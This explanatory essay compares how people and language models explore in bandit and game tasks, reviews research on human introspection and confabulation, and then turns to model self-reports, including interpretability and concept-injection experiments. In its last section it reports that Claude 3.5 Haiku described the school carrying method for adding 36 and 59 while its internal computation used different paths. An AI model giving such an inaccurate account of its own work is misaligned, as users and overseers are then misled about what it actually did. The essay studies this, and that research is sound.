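Zhang and colleagues compared people with models on two tasks. In the stable task, 45 people had played 20 games of ten rounds each on two machines whose average payouts stayed fixed within a game. In the changing task, 31 people had played 300 rounds on four machines whose averages drifted. The models received the same information as text, with a record of all earlier choices and payouts. The researchers varied how much the models wrote before choosing.

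In the stable task, people's fitted uncertainty bonus was 1.08. Suppose an average player (*β* = 0.44) is choosing between a familiar machine with an estimated payout of 4 and an uncertainty of 1, and a less familiar one with an estimated payout of 2 and an uncertainty of 3. Without the bonus, the player would choose the less familiar machine 29 per cent of the time. With the bonus, and ignoring the habit of repeating choices, this rises to 52 per cent.

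The table gives the bonus, *φ*, for people, several models and an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound).

| Player | Stable task | Changing task |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini, answering directly | −0.26 | −7.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 0.36 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 1.10 | −2.93 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 1.20 | −6.56 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 2.56 | −4.19 |
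| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.61 | −2.46 |
| UCB algorithm | 1.40 | −9.98 |

Reasoning increased directed exploration in both tasks. In the stable task, it raised Gemini almost exactly to the human level and o3-mini well above it. In the changing task, every model had a negative bonus, which suggests they avoided uncertain machines.

The row for UCB suggests that the models may have failed to go back and check whether old information still held, which is a more specific problem than a general failure to explore uncertain options. UCB adds a bonus to options it has tried less often, so its exploration is directed by design, yet its fitted bonus in the changing task is the most negative in the table. A likely reason is that the fitted formula lets uncertainty grow again when a player neglects a machine, because its payout may have drifted, whereas UCB assumes that payouts stay the same. The models may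 have behaved in a similar way. Both they and UCB settled on favourites early, and their rate of exploitation peaked around round 50, while people's stayed fairly steady.

The human figure for the changing task fell from 0.88 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15, when Zhang and colleagues left the habit of repeating choices out of the formula. The reasoning models stayed between about −2 and −4. The evidence that people and models differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that people explored in a directed way. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 missed about as many points as people did, so players can reach similar total scores in different ways.

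For the models without built-in reasoning, changing the sampling temperature had no systematic effect on the fitted values, including *β*, which is also called a temperature. If a model gives nearly all the probability to one machine, changing the sampling temperature has little effect on its choices, and the fitted *β* depends on how the model's preferences follow the payouts over many rounds.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that people given two equally good machines divided their choices almost evenly. DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 nearly always began with the machine labelled X and stayed with it. At low-randomness settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3 per cent of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9 per cent. When one machine was clearly better, raising Gemini's temperature to an extreme value of 2 made the model switch more but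 perform worse, as its choices of the better machine fell from 98 to 65 per cent.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better at the same tasks. The evidence from 2026 mostly comes from different tasks. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) asked 46 people and a range of models, including GPT-5, to find which of four buttons lit up red 90 per cent of the time. The other three did so 50 per cent of the time. Players chose which buttons to sample and then said which one they thought it was. This let the researchers measure how players gathered evidence separately from how they used it.

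Reasoning mainly helped the models use evidence. It cut the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the losses from poor sampling by 3.0. Several models drew conclusions as well as people or better, but every model sampled worse than people did. This shows that models can be worse at choosing what to look at than at reasoning about what they have seen. The result doesn't measure directed exploration, because the best strategy in this game is to keep testing the button that already looks most suspicious.

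*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared what reasoning models wrote about exploring with what they then chose. The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces. The paper reports that they reliably acted on such intentions, but a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with choices that were rarer or further from earlier ones, and was only weakly associated with covering more of the available options. When the researchers gave the models a tool that estimated uncertainty, all three associations became positive. Mentions of exploration in a trace are therefore weak evidence of how exploratory the next choice will be.

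*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews the wider literature and similarly reports that models explore with systematic inefficiencies. It cites Arumugam and Griffiths, who found that having a model carry out a classical exploration algorithm can work much better than relying on a prompt alone to produce exploration.

### Exploring with knowledge of the world

Slot-machine tasks give a language model little chance to use what it has learned from text. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses the video game *Little Alchemy 2*, in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work, so it helps to know what things are and what they might turn into.

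Over 500 attempts, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177 elements on average. GPT-4o found 35, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 found 25 and 9. People found 42 on average within 500 attempts, but 90 per cent of the 29,493 players made fewer than 500. The human average therefore appears to include many people who stopped early, which makes the models look better by comparison. Recipes for the game are also easy to find online, so some may have been in the models' training data. The large difference between o1 and the other models still needs an explanation.

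Pan and colleagues examined two strategies for exploring in a game. A player can favour elements they have rarely used, or favour elements that are likely to lead to many others, which the paper calls empowerment. For example, the element "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to only one. People used both strategies. Most models relied on trying rarely used elements and gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. A higher sampling temperature made the models try more unfamiliar elements, but it did not make them favour elements likely to lead to many others.

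The title's claim that models "think too fast" comes from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Information about how rarely an element had been used was clearest in layer 2, and the choice itself was already predictable in layer 1. Information about empowerment was clearest in layer 72, which Pan and colleagues take as a sign that the model decides before that layer. But every choice passes through all 80 layers, so later layers could still change a choice that is predictable early on. When the researchers switched off the feature most closely linked to empowerment, empowerment influenced the model's choices even less, so the late information evidently did affect them. "Too fast" describes a person in a hurry, but the pattern in the layers may have another explanation.

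Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately, comparing models with algorithms rather than people. Given the past results of five buttons and asked for the one with the best average, GPT-5-mini was right every time. When the best button depended on further numbers on a screen, all the models did worse than linear regression, a basic statistical method, even with help such as a tool for running code, which improved some of their scores. The models were much better at suggesting what to try when the options had meaning, such as films to recommend or titles for a research paper. "Exploring" therefore covers at least two skills, proposing new ideas and rechecking old ones, and a model that is good at the first may still neglect the second.

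### Forks inside a single reply

All of these studies follow a model through many separate choices. People who speak of modes often mean something that happens within one reply, where the model's probabilities are more or less spread out from token to token. Entropy measures the spread:

*H* = −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If one candidate has a probability of 0.98 and two others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.11 (using natural logarithms). With probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it is 0.83. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the plausible candidates, which is 1.1 in the first example and 2.3 in the second.

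Most positions in a reasoning trace offer hardly any choice. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, measured the entropy at 45.9 million tokens from three DeepSeek models. The 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, and much of it came from words such as "wait" and "but". Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, found "maybe", "perhaps" and "check" in the high-entropy stretches of one of the same models. (Whether a "wait" marks anything like a human second thought is a separate question.)

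The token a model chooses at these points can determine whether its answer is right. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training that rewarded correct answers to mathematical problems. The training changed the most probable token at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions. The original model's entropy at those positions was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere, and the new most probable token was almost always among its top five candidates. Earlier researchers had called such positions "forking tokens" because different choices there lead to different lines of reasoning.

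Akgül and colleagues then let the original model write and swapped in the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed. The original model then scored exactly as well as the trained one. This was almost guaranteed, because both models always took their top candidate, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's text. In a second, more informative version of the experiment, the researchers swapped tokens only where the original model's entropy was above a fixed threshold, which affected between 1.2 and 8.3 per cent of tokens. This recovered all of the improvement for one pair of models, nearly all of it for another and a good part for the rest. Random substitutes did not help, so the gain came from choosing the right token rather than from added variety.

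High entropy at a point in a reasoning trace means that several continuations are plausible, but the choice between them does not always matter. Jiang and colleagues cut traces off at high-entropy points and had the model answer from what remained. Dropping the last segment removed 26.8 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8 to 92.6 per cent.

### What a true mode switch would look like

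Entropy may vary because some places in a text allow more continuations than others, so the low-entropy stretches and the forks need not be a "precise mode" and an "exploratory mode". A driver likewise has several options at a junction and only one on the road to the next, but nobody would say that she changes mode at every junction.

The measurements don't establish two modes either. Guan and colleagues describe a long tail, in which a few tokens account for most of the entropy, but this pattern can arise with or without two distinct groups. No fixed threshold for high entropy worked across models and tasks, so instead of counting high-entropy tokens, they compare the average entropy of the latest stretch with the average for the whole trace so far. Jiang and colleagues start from the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in each trace, a rule that would pick out "high-entropy" tokens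 even in a text where entropy hardly varied.

Evidence for a real switch would have to come from the model's internal state. Researchers might find that its activations fall into two groups with little in between, and that the model stays in one group for long stretches even when the text offers many forks. They could then keep the text the same and push the activations gradually from one group towards the other. If the model's word choice, how readily it abandons a plan and how much it checks all changed abruptly at the same point, this would be good evidence of a switch. If they changed smoothly, "dial" would be the better word. If they changed independently, there would be no reason to speak of a single mode.

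Engineers can also build in a switch between reasoning and answering immediately. In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a document question-answering model to begin each reply with one of two special tokens. One token leads to written-out reasoning, the other to an immediate answer. Ordinary training had made the model always choose the immediate answer, however hard the question. The researchers therefore rewarded uncertainty about this choice early in training and decisiveness later. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which on their scale is 1 for a 50–50 choice and 0.29 for a 95–5 choice. They also rewarded the option that had produced more correct answers to the same question.

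This model has two modes, and a visible token selects whether it writes a draft before answering. Writing a draft is not necessarily exploration, because even a long draft can stick to one idea throughout. The reason for the switch is also clearer than in people, since the researchers know what they rewarded, while the trigger for a shift in the locus coeruleus remains unknown.

The Horizon Task is a simple way to test whether models without a built-in switch explore as people do. According to Zhang and colleagues, Binz and Schulz used it on GPT-3 in 2023 and found little directed exploration. A researcher could show a current model the same four payouts many times, at the same temperature, and tell it either that one choice remains or that six do. People choose the less familiar machine more often when six remain, and their choices also become noisier. A model that merely gives varied answers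 should vary them equally in both conditions.

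## How well people know their own mental processes

Psychologists who use the Horizon Task infer how people explore from their choices, without asking them. Someone who says that a chatbot switches from exploring to being precise "as people do" is usually relying instead on their memory of making such a switch. The value of that memory depends on introspection, which means reporting one's own states or processes through access that an outside observer lacks. Psychologists have argued for about half a century over how much of this access people have.

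### The stocking study

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a fake consumer survey that became the most famous evidence against introspection. The researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

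The same thing happened with 378 passers-by and four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while testing whether the smell of the clothes mattered, and they weren't sure what caused it. Perhaps people looked from left to right and, as careful shoppers do, put off deciding until they had seen more.

The stockings were identical, so nobody can have picked a pair because it really was better made. It is harder to show that any particular shopper was wrong to deny the effect of position. Suppose that 40 of 100 shoppers took the right-hand pair, and that 25 would have done so without a position effect. Position would then account for about 15 of the 40 choices, but nobody could tell which 15. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people in their studies may often have been right to say that something else mattered more. They also allow that some shoppers may have denied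 the effect to avoid looking silly.

Embarrassment is a less likely explanation for the results of their other experiments. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions. Memorising "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining an answer. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. When the researchers suggested that the pairs might have had an effect, about a third agreed, but their reports matched the real effects poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number probably affected.

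People also reported influences that did not exist. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who read the passage said it had increased the scene's impact.

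Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't use their studies to estimate how often people misjudge the causes of their behaviour in everyday life. They were also no better than their participants at guessing which details would matter.

### Plausible causes instead of observed ones

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people make these errors because they judge which causes would be plausible instead of remembering how they reached a decision. Suppose a man is asked why he enjoyed a party and says he liked the people there. On this account, he has asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his worst enemies weren't among the guests. He would give the same answer even if the people weren't the reason he enjoyed it.

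Psychologists call a sincere but false or ungrounded account of one's own behaviour confabulation. An ungrounded account can still be true. The man at the party may be right, but if he would have blamed or credited the company regardless of what happened in his head, his answer is a good guess rather than an observation.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. A group of observers who never saw the file answered only general questions, such as how much they would like someone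 if they knew she was attractive.

The table shows how closely the readers' average reports matched the details' actual effects and the observers' average guesses. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
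| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

People who read the file were accurate about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everybody knows that academic credentials should count. But observers who had not read it were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, both groups made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

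That is a good standard, but averages are a poor way to apply it. One reader may have disliked the applicant for spilling the coffee while another found it endearing. Even if both knew this about themselves, the two effects would cancel out in the average. Each correlation is also based on only five details, so a surprising result for one detail could change the correlation a lot.

### Knowing a result and knowing the process

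Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, opinions and plans. But they argue that people may have no access to the mental processes that produce these results.

An acquaintance of theirs thought he was an exception. When asked how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name, he said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This is a true report of an intermediate result, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

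People easily mistake a thought they had while solving a problem for the process that solved it, as a puzzle Norman Maier used in 1931 shows. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. One of them, a psychology professor, said that he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees and that the idea had then appeared complete. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he may have had this image, and that it may even have helped him, but they deny that having it was the process by which he solved the puzzle.

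Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third of Maier's participants mentioned the moving cord. Some of the others had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that didn't help anyone solve the puzzle. All of them credited the twirling weight, which is a more plausible source for the idea of using a weight, and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that sceptics have drawn the wrong conclusion from the stocking study because they look for knowledge of what caused a mental process, when introspection should be about the process itself. It also argues that they mistake reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, for introspection. A shopper might have been fully aware of comparing the pairs, hesitating and choosing one without knowing that its position had made the difference.

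This objection weakens the stocking study as evidence against all introspection. It does less to defend people's explanations of their own behaviour, because most of these are claims about causes. A shopper who says "I chose this pair because the knit is finer" is making a causal claim, and she can be wrong even if she clearly remembers hesitating.

### When people's reports are reliable

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave an earlier reply in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They start from short-term memory, which they take to hold perhaps four familiar items at once. They argue that people can reliably report what they have attended to while it is still in short-term memory, but can't report steps that never reached it.

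Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might think of 7 times 45, a carried 3 and an intermediate result of 315, and could say each of these aloud while working. But the sum of 3 and 4 comes straight from long-term memory, so there are no intermediate steps to report. Similarly, once practice makes a skill automatic, its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so people cannot report them.

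The strength of a person's report as evidence also depends on how the researcher asks for it. Suppose a person solving a puzzle first tried to clear a corner of the board. If the researcher asks "Did you try to clear the corner first?", a "yes" is weak evidence, since anyone could say it without remembering anything. The evidence is much stronger if the person mentions the corner unprompted while thinking aloud.

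Ericsson and Simon use this model to reinterpret Maier's puzzle. Participants who said the solution came to them in a single step did not remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. This suggests that people forgot the hint, or never attended to it for long, when it led directly to the answer. Ericsson and Simon also cite a card-sorting experiment by Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell in which people stated their rule before placing each card. People put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is impressive, but it is easier to say what one is about to do than to say why.

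Their main objection to Nisbett and Wilson is that participants could not have answered many of the questions from memory. In one study, a researcher told participants that they had tolerated more electric shock than average and asked why. Participants had not compared themselves with others during the task, so they had no comparison to remember. The stocking study has the same problem, because the effect of position appears only in a count of many shoppers' choices.

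Ericsson and Simon add that researchers in most of the studies waited too long to ask their questions. This is less convincing, because Nisbett and Wilson write that they and others nearly always asked immediately, often within seconds, and they asked the shoppers for reasons as soon as each had announced a choice. The two papers still agree that when people have no memory that answers a question, they answer with a theory instead and may not notice.

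### Reasons for a choice that someone did not make

Confabulation is hard to detect because researchers rarely know the true reasons for a person's choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem by asking people for reasons that could not be true. They describe their experiments on what they call choice blindness in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006).

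In the original 2005 study, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter asked for their reasons. On some of these trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs using a double-card trick, so participants had to explain why they preferred the face they had just rejected. They detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only in an interview afterwards.

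A second study collected more reasons. Eighty people each judged 15 pairs of faces, with four seconds per pair. Every participant gave reasons for six choices, and the researchers swapped the photographs in three of those six. Participants noticed 27.5 per cent of the swaps.

Participants who did not notice the swap usually had no trouble explaining a choice they had not made. One said the woman in the swapped picture looked very kind and resembled a good friend. Another said they liked big eyes, and a third said the choice had been easier this time because the woman looked "much more alive".

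If people normally remember their reasons, the reasons they give for choosing a swapped face should sound different from ordinary ones. Johansson and colleagues expected them to be less emotional, less detailed and less certain. In the 2005 study, independent raters who did not know which reports followed a swap found no such differences. For the second study, Johansson and colleagues compared 228 ordinary reports with 163 that followed an unnoticed swap. They counted types of words and used a statistical method that places texts with similar vocabulary close together. They again found very few differences.

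A participant who explains why she chose a swapped photograph can't be remembering her reasons, because she chose the other face. Explanations for swapped photographs resemble those for photographs people did choose, which suggests that people may often make up reasons for ordinary choices too, by looking at the photograph and finding something to like. But similar wording doesn't prove this. "Nice eyes" could be a real memory or an invention, and people who prefer big eyes can truthfully say so about either face. Participants also chose between strangers in four seconds, so they may have had few reasons to remember. The results don't show that people would miss a swap after a carefully considered choice, such as buying a house after a year of looking.

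### A test of what people know about their choices

Some of the best evidence that people know how they choose comes from choices between houses. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. The studies used a four-step method to compare what people said about their choices with what could be inferred from the choices.

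Participants first made 100 choices, each between two options. In three of the studies, the options were imaginary rental homes, each described in a table by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the other two, they were real films. Participants were asked to pay attention to how they were choosing but were not told that they would have to report on it later.

In the second step, the report, participants rate how much they cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and say how closely each matches what they did. The shortcuts are deciding by a single attribute, counting several attributes equally, and noting only which option is better on each attribute without considering by how much.

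In the third step, the researchers fit mathematical models to the 100 choices without looking at the report. Their models give option *A* a value equal to the sum of its scores *x*ₐ on the attributes, each multiplied by a weight *w*ₐ that stands for how much the attribute matters:

*V*(*A*) = Σₐ *w*ₐ*x*ₐ

The values of *A* and *B* then give the chance of choosing *A*, by the same formula as for players at the slot machines. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home *A* scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home *B* scores 0.4 and 1.0. Home *A* has a value of 0.715 to this renter (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2) and home *B* only 0.50, so the renter will probably choose *A*. Someone who counts the two attributes equally will probably choose *B*, whose scores add up to 1.4, compared with 1.1 for *A*. It is hard to infer much from one choice, but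 after 100 choices some weights and shortcuts fit much better than others. The three shortcuts can combine into six methods of choosing, including one that uses none of them. To check the procedure, Morris and colleagues created artificial choosers with known methods and weights. The fitting identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 per cent of them and recovered the weights nearly perfectly.

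The fourth step compares each person's reported weights with their fitted weights. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of people choosing homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the home renters had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. When the researchers left such people out, the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People knew less about their method, with between 35 and 47 per cent identifying the right combination of shortcuts, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance.

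Accuracy alone would not answer Nisbett and Wilson's argument, so Morris and colleagues also recruited observers. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant and then answered the same questions about that person. Only the observers earned more money for better answers, but the participants were still more accurate. The participants' average correlations were 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films, compared with about 0.63 and 0.32 for the observers.

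This is a harder test than the one with the job applicant, because the observers saw every choice instead of a one-line description. Each person's results are also analyzed separately, so individual likes and dislikes don't cancel out. People evidently knew something about their own choices that a motivated stranger could not work out from seeing those choices. Most experts expected them to know less. When the researchers described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, and senior faculty predicted 0.32.

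The result doesn't prove that people observed themselves choosing, since a renter, for example, may know from experience that she hates small flats and report that. Morris and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they shared traits such as age and race with the person they were judging. They suggest a stronger test, in which researchers would secretly alter how people choose and see whether those people can report the change.

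The setting also favoured accurate reports because the attributes were labelled in a table, unlike the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about influences that are plausible and easy to notice, such as the size of a home. The new evidence contradicts their further claim that outsiders will do just as well, at least for choices of this kind, but it does not show that people would notice a hidden influence.

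Accuracy varied widely between people, from near-perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not find out why. People's ratings of how well they understood themselves did not predict their accuracy, so a confident account of one's own mind is not much more trustworthy than a hesitant one.

### What this means for "as people do"

A copywriter who has spent a morning on a slogan might say, "First I was exploring, and then I switched to being precise." Much of this may be true. She can remember writing down twenty strange ideas and later checking one of them for ambiguity. She also knows what she was trying to do at each stage, and even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know this about themselves.

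The word "switched" also implies that something in her changed from one state to another and that this change explains the difference in her work. She may have observed this, or she may have learned it from advice on writing, which has long separated having ideas from editing them and so makes a switch a plausible explanation for anyone's productive morning. If she learned it, the human half of "as people do" is a folk theory, an everyday explanation that people pick up from one another without testing it. A folk theory can be right, and scientists take a switch in the brain seriously, as the theory about the locus coeruleus shows. But her account can't confirm that theory, since she would probably give the same account whether her work had changed abruptly or gradually.

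Her drafts would be better evidence. If the slogans became steadily more alike from nine o'clock to noon, what she produced did not change suddenly. The method of Morris and colleagues could also help, but it would need to be modified because it assumes that people use the same weights and shortcuts throughout. Researchers could let people make a hundred choices, ask whether and when they became more precise, then fit the choices before and after that point separately. Observers who had seen all the choices could also guess the point. If people placed it more accurately than observers did, they would know something about their own switching. None of the studies described here has tested this.

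People and chatbots can both give false accounts of themselves. This similarity is often used to defend chatbots, but it doesn't show that the failures have the same cause. Even among people, false explanations have several causes. Maier's participants may have forgotten the hint, some shoppers may have been embarrassed, and the participants with the swapped photographs could find new reasons in the face they were looking at.

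The way to correct a false self-report depends on its cause. Suppose the copywriter says that she switched at eleven, but her drafts show no change at that time. If she has forgotten the order of events, asking her every ten minutes should make her more accurate. If she is relying on a theory of how writing works, asking more often may only produce more theory. Suppose a chatbot produces the same sentence about a slogan it has just written, and its drafts show no such change either. Those drafts are usually still in the text it processes, so forgetting is a less likely explanation. Even if the two false statements matched word for word, we would have to investigate each separately. One false statement also doesn't show that the chatbot can never report correctly about itself, just as the stocking study doesn't show this about people.

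A language model can also get the sentence from its training text, without any access to its own processes. That text contains many descriptions by people of how they brainstormed first and became careful later. When a user asks how the model wrote a slogan, "I explored several directions and then refined the best one" is a likely continuation, even if the model wrote down the first slogan that scored well, at the same temperature throughout and without switching modes. The copywriter learned the phrase from other people too, but she also remembers the morning, and Morris and colleagues give some reason to think that people can use such private knowledge. Experiments on models' self-reports could test whether a model can do anything similar.

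Nisbett and Wilson's standard is useful for such experiments because it doesn't require the model to work like a person. A researcher could show a second model the slogan, the drafts and the same question. If the second model's account of how the first model wrote the slogan is just as accurate, the first model's own account gives no evidence of introspection, even if it is entirely true.

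## When a model explains itself

Language models also give false accounts of their own work, and in one case researchers could compare the account with what had happened inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer.

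### Two ways to add 36 and 59

A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its role is hard to identify. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network made of features, units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They used these features to draw a graph of how they influence one another as the network produces an answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

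The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One approximates the sum. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other computes only the last digit. Its features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. The approximate path is off by three, and the last-digit path doesn't distinguish 95 from 25. Together they give the right answer, because 95 is the number near 92 that ends in 5.

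The model's explanation instead gave the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. Neither path has a carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the longer conversation that contained the explanation, and found the same features active.

They think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas the two paths developed because they helped it predict the right number, and nothing required the explanation to match them. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who give a plausible cause instead of an observed one. The explanation is false as a report of what the model did, but it is still a correct way to reach 95, and a user who asks "How did you get that?" may want a justification more than an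 account of the model's computation.

The trace itself could be wrong, since the researchers get a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it covers a small part of the computation. But the evidence for the last-digit feature is fairly good, because the feature also works in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. It is active when the model is about to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

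The example shows that a model can do one thing and describe another. It can't show how often this happens, and other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix with a "Clock" algorithm. To test whether models can ever report on themselves correctly, researchers need cases where they know the true answer.

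### Preferences that training put there

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) arranged such a case by choosing the true answer themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, summarises their experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which had three steps:

1. The researchers generated random numbers for how much each attribute of an option should count in a decision.
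2. They trained the models further, so that the models made decisions according to those numbers.
3. They asked the models to report the numbers, without letting them see any of their own decisions.

The models' reports were accurate, and further training could improve them.

The random numbers matter because common sense can't predict them. Suppose a model choosing between flats is randomly assigned to care a great deal about ceiling height and hardly at all about rent. If it described its preferences based on what people generally want in a flat, it would wrongly put rent near the top. In the study of the job applicant, by contrast, common sense was enough to explain the ratings of intelligence. Hiding the decisions also matters, because a model that saw them could have inferred its preferences from them as any outsider would.

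The model could still have described its preferences accurately without observing a decision, because training may have stored a fact about those preferences along with the preferences themselves. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The experiment therefore shows that a model can have accurate knowledge about itself that it did not get from the prompt, but not that the model monitored anything while it was deciding.

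Other researchers have compared a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's guesses, as Nisbett and Wilson recommended. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations, and each did better than a different model trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and colleagues objected that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. After accounting for similarity, they found no extra advantage for self-prediction. Lindsey thinks these studies concern self-knowledge, and that "introspection" should mean access to a state the model is in at the time.

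### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested that kind of access by changing the state and asking the model about it. He counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four conditions. The description must be accurate. It must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must affect the description inside the network, not through words the model has already written, which anyone could read. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than only turning the state into words.

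Lindsey explains the last condition with an example. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is likely to say "love", and ask it what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then continue with "love" because that word is now the most probable. The sentence is true, but the model need not have recognised anything about its state before finishing it.

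His main experiment, which he calls concept injection, works as follows:

1. **Find the pattern for a concept.** Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", with one of 50 words in place of "bread", and recorded its activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average of its activations for other words. In symbols, *v* = *h*(bread) − *h*(average), where *h* stands for the activations in one layer.
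2. **Ask the question.** He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. **Add the pattern.** On injection trials, he changed the activations in that layer from *h* to *h* + *αv* while the model processed the question and wrote its answer. The number *α* sets the strength. On control trials, he added nothing.
4. **Grade the answer.** Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the answer was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before the first mention of the concept, since otherwise the model could have noticed the odd word in its own output.

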